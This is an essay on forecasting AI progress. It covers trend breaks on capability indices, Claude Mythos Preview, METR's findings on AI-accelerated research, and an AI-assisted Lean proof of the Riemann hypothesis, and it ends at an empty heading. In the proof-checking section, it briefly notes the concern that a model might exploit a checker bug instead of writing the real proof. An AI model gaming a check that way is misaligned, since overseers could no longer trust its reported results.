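The closest equivalent in AI is a model that a company has built but not released. Outsiders see nothing for months and then see all the progress at once. A forecaster who learns about such models should add them to her chart, but date them consistently. If she dates older models by release and recent ones by completion, the line will bend upwards even if the pace hasn't changed. If the trend on the ECI is 14 points a year, dating a model three months too early puts it 3.5 points above the line.

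Companies also seldom disclose how much computation and money went into a model, so forecasters may have to infer it from prices. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd took this as some evidence that the model was about five times larger. That is a reasonable guess, though a company can also charge more because customers will pay more.

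Some abilities grow without anyone having a good test for them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found no benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code that left the best models much room to improve. Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in this skill, but the startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic had showcased, so some of the ability evidently existed already.

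Measures may also jump more when people pay little attention to them. AI Impacts notes that the Atlantic record rose much more steadily when liners were competing for it than later, when pilots cared less about it, but treats this as only weak evidence. It still gives forecasters some reason to be slower to infer a lasting break when AI jumps on a test that companies had previously ignored.

### How to test for a change of slope

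If hidden progress doesn't explain a jump, the forecaster still has to decide whether the new rate will last. Comparing how well curves fit past results can't settle this, because a curve that can bend will fit them at least as well as a straight line, even if the bend only follows random scatter. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted results they hadn't been fitted to.

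The study compared eight candidates, from a single straight line (the slowest) to a hyperbola (the fastest). Another candidate used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models, which allowed both a jump in level and a change in slope.

For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and used it to predict later ones. They then added one result at a time, refitting the curves and making new predictions, until they ran out of data. Their main score was the typical error over the following six months. They also removed results one at a time, or in small blocks, to see whether a different curve would score best.

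The pair of lines did best on the three measures that showed acceleration, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast after an initial jump. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test supports a faster pace but doesn't establish the exact rate. It also doesn't show that reasoning caused the whole change, because companies were expanding reinforcement learning and letting models use more computation per answer during the same few months.

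Long-range forecasts remain very sensitive to the choice of curve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four models to METR's results. The models describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay, raises the more basic objection that nobody can say whether AI is speeding up without a scale on which every point represents the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. This objection has some force against the ECI. In Epoch AI's list of scores, the record for models without reasoning rose from about 126 to 138, while the record for reasoning models rose from about 137 to 162. If points above 137 are easier to gain, progress would look faster even if its true pace had not changed.

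The objection is weaker when progress speeds up on several scales at the same time. To explain every speedup this way, someone has to assume that each scale happens to become easier at the level models had reached in late 2024. That could be true of one scale, but it is an unlikely coincidence for three. However, all three lean towards programming and mathematics, so they provide less evidence than three independent measures would.

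### How long the 2024 break took to become clear

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, and Epoch AI published its test 19 months later. Some delay was unavoidable. After a level jump, only the results that follow it can show the new slope, and a slope based on a few results is very uncertain. If scores scatter around their line with standard deviation σ, then

standard error of the slope = σ / √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average)

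The table assumes a new record model every two months and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Both are invented.

| Models since the break | Months from first to last | Standard error of the new rate, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 12 | 1.7 |

If progress rises from 6 points a year to 14, the increase of 8 is barely larger than the standard error with three models. The forecaster needs at least four models over six months before the increase is twice the standard error. She has to wait longer if progress is more erratic.

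In practice, she also had to work out when the level jump had ended. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and the full o1 scored 142.7 three months later. Suppose she treated the whole gain up to o1 as a one-off and expected scores to rise 6 points a year from then on. The table compares her forecasts with four of the later record scores from Epoch AI.

| Record model | Date | Score | Forecast from a level jump | Points above the forecast |
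|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 144.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 148.2 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 150.0 | 8.6 |

She could reasonably have ignored the gap in April 2025, since each score is uncertain by a point or two. By November, all six records since o1 had been above her forecast, and the gap had doubled since April, though it had not widened with every record. If the gain had been a one-off, the gap should have stayed close to zero.

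METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace might have increased in 2024. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, with no very large jumps. He was mildly disappointed, because he had thought much faster progress was possible, including an eight-hour time horizon by then.

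A forecaster following AI Impacts' rule of starting a new trend after two jumps in a row would have switched fairly quickly here. One who waited for a formal test would have kept using the old rate for more than a year after it stopped fitting the data.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published results for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after it released Claude Opus 4.6. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, rose steadily up to Opus 4.6 and then jumped. Anthropic measured the change by fitting one slope before a chosen breakpoint and another after it.

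| Breakpoint | Earlier rate, in points a year | Later rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | about 4.3 |

The higher ratio is a very weak basis for a forecast. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later rate depends almost entirely on two models released 61 days apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the later rate would have been about 45 points a year instead of 67. The lower ratio covers a longer period, but it still depends heavily on Mythos Preview.

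Measuring a model's distance from the old trend line is safer because it doesn't require estimating a new slope from so few models. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the earlier rate of improvement at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line, a lead of about five months at that rate.

Epoch AI found a similar lead on a narrower measure. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and fitted a trend line to models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later that April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend.

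Some people had compared the two models and seen hardly any difference, partly because Anthropic had allowed tests of two versions of its model. An early version was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version available to Anthropic's partners from April was much stronger. Both companies' models also scored near the maximum on many of the original tests, so Anthropic's lead became clear only after researchers introduced harder ones.

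Another striking graph showed that 21 major organisations had reported 142% more serious software weaknesses in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations searching for weaknesses with its model. More spending on an older model might have produced much of the same rise. At curl, a heavily checked software project whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor weakness. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a clear advance in the skills covered by Epoch's index, but that its advantage in finding weaknesses on a fixed budget was uncertain.

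#### The rival explanations

Todd considered several explanations for the leap on Anthropic's index. It could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up with its rivals. Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training computation that it couldn't repeat. Models might have started to learn general skills that help with tasks of any length, in which case progress on long tasks should keep accelerating. Or AI might already have been speeding up Anthropic's research enough to produce better models faster.

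Todd thought the fluke and the increase in computation were more plausible explanations than faster research. Anthropic's staff had estimated in an informal poll that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Todd preferred an estimate of 1.6 times by Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Higher productivity doesn't provide more computation for experiments, so Todd expected overall progress to be only about 1.2 times as fast. Even that gain could not have contributed much to Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had built most of the model with the help of its predecessors.

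Outsiders estimated Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's public index at about 161, close to the existing trend, which seemed to support the fluke explanation. However, a commenter on Todd's article pointed out that this estimate was only converted from Anthropic's own scores. It could help compare Anthropic's model with those of other companies, but it was not independent evidence of how good the model was.

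METR's time horizons couldn't settle the matter either. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about fifteen months of progress at one doubling every four months, so the measurement could easily miss a lead of six or seven months. Mythos Preview was even harder to measure because Todd expected its time horizon to be around 40 hours, while the longest task in the set would take a person about 30.

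#### Opus 4.7 returns to the line

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line on Anthropic's index, which put it about one month ahead of that trend.

This was fairly weak evidence for a one-off gain, though it looked strong. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it didn't test whether the best models were now improving faster. It also appeared too soon to benefit much from any help that Mythos Preview gave to researchers. If the chance of such a result was 70% after a one-off gain from a larger model and 50% after a lasting shift to faster improvement, the result favours the one-off gain by only 1.4 to 1.

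In April 2026, a forecaster therefore had good reason to think that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, but little reason to extend the new slope. A level jump was most likely, though she could reasonably have given a lasting change in slope a probability of perhaps 25%.

### The evidence from autumn 2026

The most direct evidence came from inside Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR conducted an eleven-week investigation, examining data on released and unreleased models, computation and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed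 about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Lorica reports that the estimate of two ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can't check that evidence, but METR's willingness to stand by its conclusion should still count as some evidence for it.

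The unreleased models matter most for judging whether the slope changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos Preview with an otherwise unchanged rate. He argues that the newer internal models rule this out, since they continue the faster line and raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. A change of slope would produce this pattern, but "rule out" is too strong when some of METR's analyses give a ratio as low as 1.1. Still, a forecaster who favoured the single jump in April should now favour a change of slope at Anthropic.

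She can make a rough check with the public scores from Epoch AI.

| Models compared | Earlier rate, in points a year | Later rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Claude models: 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, then to Fable 5 | 10.9 | 23.2 | 2.1 |
| Opus models only: Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, then to Opus 5 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 1.3 |

The first row agrees with METR's estimate. The second suggests that much of the speed-up came from new kinds of model above the Opus line. Neither ratio is precise, because each rate depends on two scores and a typical score is uncertain by two or three points.

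#### Did researchers become productive enough?

If AI assistance doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more productive than Todd had assumed in the spring. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better methods. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace to double. They have to improve 3 times as fast if they had supplied half of past progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they had supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

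Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. In a simple model that gives them equal weight,

rate of new methods ∝ √(labour × computation for experiments)

If computation is fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so making research 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

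The agreement is encouraging but not very strong. Todd had cut the staff's spring estimate from 4 to 1.6 because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. The same proportional cut would reduce 12 to about 5, close to the bottom of Cotra's range. Cotra also works at METR, though not on this project, and she hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

These figures don't show that Todd misread Mythos Preview. METR thought causes other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025, when Anthropic was presumably developing the model. The leap in April may have been mostly a one-off, even if research feedback later kept the pace high.

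#### Time horizons in November

METR's other report that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covered public models from across the field. It found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

| Period or report | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
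| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| First part of 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The latest pace is about twice the rate from 2019 to early 2025, but only about a quarter faster than the rate Greenblatt calculated for 2025. METR had also added longer tasks in the meantime, so even the smaller difference may partly reflect the change in the test. The time horizons are strong evidence of the change that began in 2024, but much weaker evidence of another in 2026.

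The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's score. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long each task takes a person. A systematic error could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how quickly they double.

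Errors that grow with task length can change the trend's slope. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had cut recent time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. At one doubling every four months, a 20% cut equals about 1.3 months of progress. Another possible error is that the people who timed the harder tasks were more skilled than those who timed the easier ones. ErnestScribbler raised this possibility, but METR's published data weren't enough to test it.

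Some doublings of task length may also be harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had already reached about 50 minutes by early 2025. This suggests that the chart exaggerated some of the earlier progress, in which case the later acceleration was larger than the doubling times imply.

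METR's evidence for faster progress also comes mainly from tasks with checkable answers, and models did much worse on its tasks that rely heavily on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

#### A steady rate at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI was writing most of the company's production code. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and investment. A company would see this pattern if there were a level jump or faster growth in inputs. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's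 help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

The reports from Anthropic and Google DeepMind can both be right. Companies may gain different amounts from AI assistance, and METR's figure is lower, at 1.4, when it includes other companies' models, which fits a speed-up that was strongest at Anthropic. A faster company also has little effect on the field's record until it takes the lead. On the public ECI, Opus 4.5 was about 3 points behind the record in November 2025. If Anthropic then gained 28 points a year while the record rose by 14, it would take about two and a half months to catch up, and the record would start to rise faster only after that.

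The public record had not clearly broken from the earlier trend by the summer of 2026. A line that starts at o1's score and rises 14 points a year reaches 161.5 in late April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7. It reaches 163.3 in early June, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5. By December 2026, a forecaster should have thought it likely that Anthropic's rate of progress had changed. She had much less reason to apply Anthropic's speed-up to every company, or to assume that the speed-up would keep growing.

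### What to check after a jump

Four checks can help a forecaster distinguish a lasting break from the alternatives. She can start the first on the day of the announcement, but the last takes months.

She should first check whether any of the inputs (computation, spending and the number of people) rose faster than usual, and whether that growth can continue. A company that makes its model five times larger gets a real gain, but it can't necessarily afford another fivefold increase a few months later. If inputs explain the result, she should expect a one-time jump in level unless she has a reason to forecast further increases. To compare the models fairly, she should give the older one the same budget as the new one.

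Next, she should check for precursors by looking for a related measure that had been rising for years, and for a threshold that kept its gains out of the record, as range did for planes. In AI, this often means testing whether earlier models could already do part of the task. She can also assume the best plausible result for the missing period, as AI Impacts did for Concorde. If the jump remains, an untracked trend probably doesn't fully explain it.

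The third check is to look for the same jump in a second measure, preferably one from a different organisation that uses different tasks. The outside estimate of Mythos Preview's score failed this check because it reused Anthropic's data. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was better because it drew on tests from many organisations, but it covered only one field. If a second measure shows no jump, the first may still be right about its own tasks, but the forecaster should limit her update to those tasks.

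A forecaster can determine the slope only from later releases, and she should write down what each explanation predicts before they appear. In April 2026, she could have made these forecasts of how Anthropic's best model would score on the company's own index six months later.

| Explanation of Mythos Preview | Points above the old line in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fluke or artefact | 0 |
| Level jump | 5.8 |
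| Change of slope, to twice the old rate | 12.6 |

The gap between the forecasts for a level jump and a change of slope grows by about 1.1 points a month. It is 2.3 points after two months, which ordinary variation between models could hide, and 6.8 points after six months, which it probably couldn't. She should also decide in advance which releases will count, because a cheaper model like Opus 4.7 can fall on the old trend line when the best models no longer do.

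## How far one result should move other forecasts

A forecaster who has worked out how fast AI is improving at one task still has to decide how much to change her forecasts for other tasks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a hard case because some people took it as a warning about AI in general and others as news about mathematics.

### The proof and how people checked it

The Riemann Hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives an easy version: the number of primes up to n is very close to what it would be if each integer x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, with an error never much larger than √n. Up to a million, this rule predicts about 78,627 primes. There are 78,498, so the error is 129, well below the √n of 1,000. Mathematicians had assumed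 for decades that the pattern always holds, so only the proof was a surprise.

Levent Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, puts the length of the AI's explanation at over 250,000 pages. That is too long for anyone to read in a weekend, but dozens of people could run the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

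The number of checkers mattered because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in them. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that people had started to wonder whether a model might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. He had just built a checker with its own proof of reliability, and it was among those that accepted Alpöge's code. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules passed Lean's own checker. A forecaster could therefore rule out an artefact within a day or two, which is almost never possible with a benchmark score.

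*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude reached the proof. Alpöge says he was already planning to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to the right version of the problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him near the finish. The result is strong evidence of what a leading number theorist can do with an unreleased model, but weaker evidence of what the model could do without him.

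### What forecasters expected

After the announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that just one week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. Häggström also gives 2035 as the central estimate on Metaculus. The Metaculus estimate had been April 2044 in mid-2025, according to a list of related questions on *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021). The table adds two forecasts reported by Williams and a June 2026 market price listed by Coinrithm, a site that collects prediction markets.

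| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Metaculus | April 2044, with the middle half of the range from June 2030 to February 2075 |
| June 2026 | Manifold, a prediction market | 42% chance that AI resolves the hypothesis before 2035 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | The 2040s |
| Autumn 2026 | Superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) | 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem falls by the end of the year |
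| October 2026 | The mathematician Terence Tao | An AI-assisted proof in about 2050 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | 2035 |

Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus forecasters rarely update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. A median in 2035 also leaves some chance of an early proof, about 0.7% a month if the chance is the same every month.

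Claude did worse. Asked about a 40-day window, it gave a probability of 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. On later review, it decided that its biggest error was failing to treat the question itself as evidence. People are more likely to ask whether a famous problem will be solved this month if they have just heard that it has been.

### A break or the next step

The proof came exactly six months after OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Williams describes as the first somewhat famous problem to fall this way. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts at once, each of which, by Häggström's description, solved a well-known and important open problem. (Williams counts 706 significant results.)

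One of the manuscripts proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis states that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had known only that the zeros were less than 1/2 away from it. OpenAI's October result reduced the maximum distance to 3/8, and Alpöge's proof reduced it to zero six weeks later, in November. By this measure, the first result made a quarter of the progress and the second made the rest. But Aaronson thinks the October result already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory, in which case Alpöge's proof added much less. Neither measure shows how difficult the proofs were, which is what a forecaster would most like to know.

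Alpöge's own timeline runs from another OpenAI announcement of 6 October, on the Stepanov determinant, to 16 November. He says his argument descends from a method of Stepanov's. The October release therefore seems to have given him a starting point, as well as warning forecasters.

The proof looks to me mostly like the next step in a trend that date forecasts had failed to follow. In half a year, AI went from solving a somewhat famous problem to solving the most famous one, with several stages in between. A forecast for one problem can miss progress like this because the problem's status doesn't change until it is solved. Such a forecast naturally starts from people's 167 years of failure, but that record was a good guide only while people were doing the work. The Metaculus estimate moved from the 2040s to 2035 between July and November, which was too slow.

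Even so, forecasters couldn't have predicted November 2026 from the trend. Nobody had a scale for the difficulty of open problems, so they couldn't extend a line to the Riemann hypothesis as David Levy had extended one to the world chess champion. On 7 October a forecaster could have defended a 5% or 10% chance of a proof by the end of the year, but I can't see how she could have defended 50%. Aaronson's answer seems about right. The night before the announcement, someone at dinner asked him whether a proof was still several years away, and he said nobody should be sure of such things any more.

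Months before Alpöge's proof, Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had shown other mathematicians a 940-page manuscript aimed at the same result. He says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If it turns out to work, the hypothesis could be proved by human methods by 2026, and Alpöge's proof is weaker evidence about AI.

### How a result moves another forecast

An AI's proof about prime numbers doesn't make any model better at legal advice, so it should change a forecast about legal advice only if it changes what the forecaster believes about something that affects both mathematical and legal ability, such as a training method or the amount of computation companies can afford.

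Suppose the shared cause is a general method that lets models work for weeks on any problem whose answer a computer can check. A forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that companies have such a method. She puts the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis this year at 40% if they do and 5% if they don't. If the proof arrives, then by Bayes' rule she should raise her probability that companies have the method from 30% to 77%.

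She also has forecasts for two other milestones. All the numbers are invented.

| Milestone by the end of 2027 | Chance if the method exists | Chance if it doesn't | Forecast before the proof | Forecast after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong link: AI finds a much faster way to train models | 80% | 20% | 38% | 66% |
| Weak link: AI plans a research programme that experts would choose to fund | 35% | 25% | 28% | 33% |

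The same proof moves one forecast by 28 points and the other by 5. The general rule is

change in the other forecast = change in belief in the shared cause × (chance of the milestone with the cause − chance without it)

The update is 47 points × 0.6 = 28.2 points for the strong link and 47 points × 0.1 = 4.7 points for the weak link. The rule assumes that the proof affects the milestones only through this one cause. If she thinks a brilliant mathematician with an ordinary model could have produced the proof, she should raise the 5%, which shrinks both updates.

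As with GPT-3, people who were already nearly convinced have less to learn. Someone who was 90% sure of the method beforehand would raise her forecast for faster training only from 74% to 79%. Some forecasters were in roughly this position by November. Ten days before the proof, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had already moved its forecasts for fully automated AI research to 2027, because of METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic. That estimate was direct evidence about AI research, so these forecasters had less to learn from a proof in number theory.

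The result presumably bears most on forecasts about other famous problems in mathematics. Within a week, the odds on a real-money market that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. (P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, although he thought the 5% had been too low. He also thought the market's 16% chance of a verified answer in the 37 days left in the year was too high, while its odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 seemed to him too low to make sense. When a market's odds for different dates are inconsistent, a jump in those odds is a poor guide to how much informed people have updated.

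### What spread from Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue could only play chess. Its chess chips and hand-tuned evaluation function were useless for Go, where a program first beat a top professional almost nineteen years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, using a different method. Forecasters who brought forward their dates for other abilities because of Deep Blue were mostly wrong to do so.

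AlphaGo's method, in which a neural network guides a search and learns from the results, spread much further. DeepMind removed the parts specific to Go and applied versions of the method to several other problems.

| Program | Year | Task | What scored each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Chess and shogi | Who won the game |
| MuZero | 2019 | Atari video games, without being given the rules | Points in the game |
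| AlphaTensor | 2022 | Faster ways to multiply matrices | The number of multiplications |
| AlphaProof | 2024 | Problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad | Whether Lean accepted the proof |

AlphaGo's methods spread to other board games less than two years after the match against Lee Sedol, but took more than eight years to reach olympiad mathematics. In each case a computer could score an attempt with little computation, so the program could learn from millions of attempts. AlphaGo is therefore good evidence that methods spread between tasks that can be scored automatically, but also that they may spread slowly.

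AlphaGo's method did not lead to the systems that changed most forecasts of general AI. GPT-3 learned to predict text, without playing against itself or searching a tree of moves. Silver and Hassabis had hoped that their methods would help with the analysis of diseases, and DeepMind did advance biology when AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold learned mainly from known protein structures. Like AlphaGo, it had DeepMind's budget and faith in deep learning behind it, but it shared less of AlphaGo's method. A forecaster in 2016 who expected that method to bring DeepMind progress in biology would have been right about the progress but partly wrong about the reason for it.

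The Riemann proof differs from both cases because Claude is a general language model, and the same kind of model writes software and answers medical questions. A forecaster can often give a closely related model other work and see how it does, whereas with Deep Blue she had to guess whether anyone could adapt the method.

### The case for a large update

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to generalize and "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He points out that this includes making AI better at making AI. He compares the announcement to a private company revealing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. The uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the same process may enrich it that far, and outsiders can't predict when.

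He also argues that this result differs from earlier ones. After those, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but the Riemann hypothesis, he says, was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Häggström cites Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who later helped check the proof and who said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet".

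Naming a milestone in advance protects a forecaster from choosing a striking result afterwards. The protection here is a little weaker than Yudkowsky suggests, because more than one milestone was named as a warning, and people naturally remember the one that was reached. Häggström had planned to cite a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as another example of the Riemann warning, but when he looked it up, he found that Alexander had written about P versus NP. Naming a milestone in advance also doesn't make it a good test. Hofstadter named chess in advance, and success at chess turned out to be little evidence of general intelligence.

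One objection is that a problem solved sooner than expected may have been easier than expected. Häggström considers this mostly a way to avoid the conclusion, and he quotes a reply by Nate Soares, who has long warned about AI risk. Soares accepts the point but says that finding radically more efficient AI algorithms may then be easier than expected too. His reply works if experts misjudged both problems for the same reason, for example because they underestimated how much a model gains by combining ideas from many fields. It is weaker where the problems differ. Claude could test each step of a proof almost for free, while a new training method needs experiments, which are expensive at large scale.

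The best evidence for Yudkowsky's side comes from AI research itself, much of which is easy to score. In September, before the proof, METR's (2026) summary of its tests judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, which is the kind of work Yudkowsky has in mind. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

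### Work that a computer can't check

Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. Models could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in mathematics and code, but it is harder to use where success is vaguely defined or takes years to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

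In November METR published results on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

METR had used a test of this second kind in September. Its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) lists Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of arguments about subjects such as decision theory and AI safety. Epoch AI explains that the dataset contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, and that a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and those of experts. The experts supplied only about one and a half ratings per argument (2,140 in total), so it is hard to measure how much they disagree or how high a model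 with excellent judgement could score.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, but he said a fuller understanding would need much more work. I agree. METR has only a few of these tasks (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), so they are good evidence of a gap but poor evidence of how long it will last. They also show progress, since METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests a year earlier and now rates Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

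#### Naam's comparison with company data

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. He used data from OpenAI and Google on how their models perform inside the companies to find how long a task a model can complete 80% of the time, then compared that with an extrapolation from benchmark scores. Faisal reports the company figures in minutes, and multiplying them by Naam's ratios gives the benchmark figures.

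| Company | Task length from company data | Task length implied by benchmarks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | About 9 hours | 33 |
| Google | 9 minutes | About 6 hours | 41 |

OpenAI itself reported that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, so the gap exists. Its size is much less certain, because Naam's benchmark figures are estimates converted from ECI scores rather than measured task lengths. The ratio also depends on which models he compares. His ratio of 33 for OpenAI uses the same models for both figures. Using the best models available on 1 September instead gives a benchmark figure of 26.7 hours and a ratio of 133.

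Naam has also received the objection that some tasks are impossible. This objection is serious given the 80% standard. If a fifth of the tasks employees assign can't be done, perhaps because a file is missing or the request makes no sense, even a perfect model would only just reach 80%. Another objection is that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead.

His more important claim is that the gap is growing. He bases this on the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete, which rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A growing gap would mean that models are improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, whereas a fixed gap would leave the rate of progress unchanged. Four months of data from one company can't establish that the gap is growing, but they are a good reason to ask for more data.

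#### How much the uncheckable part matters

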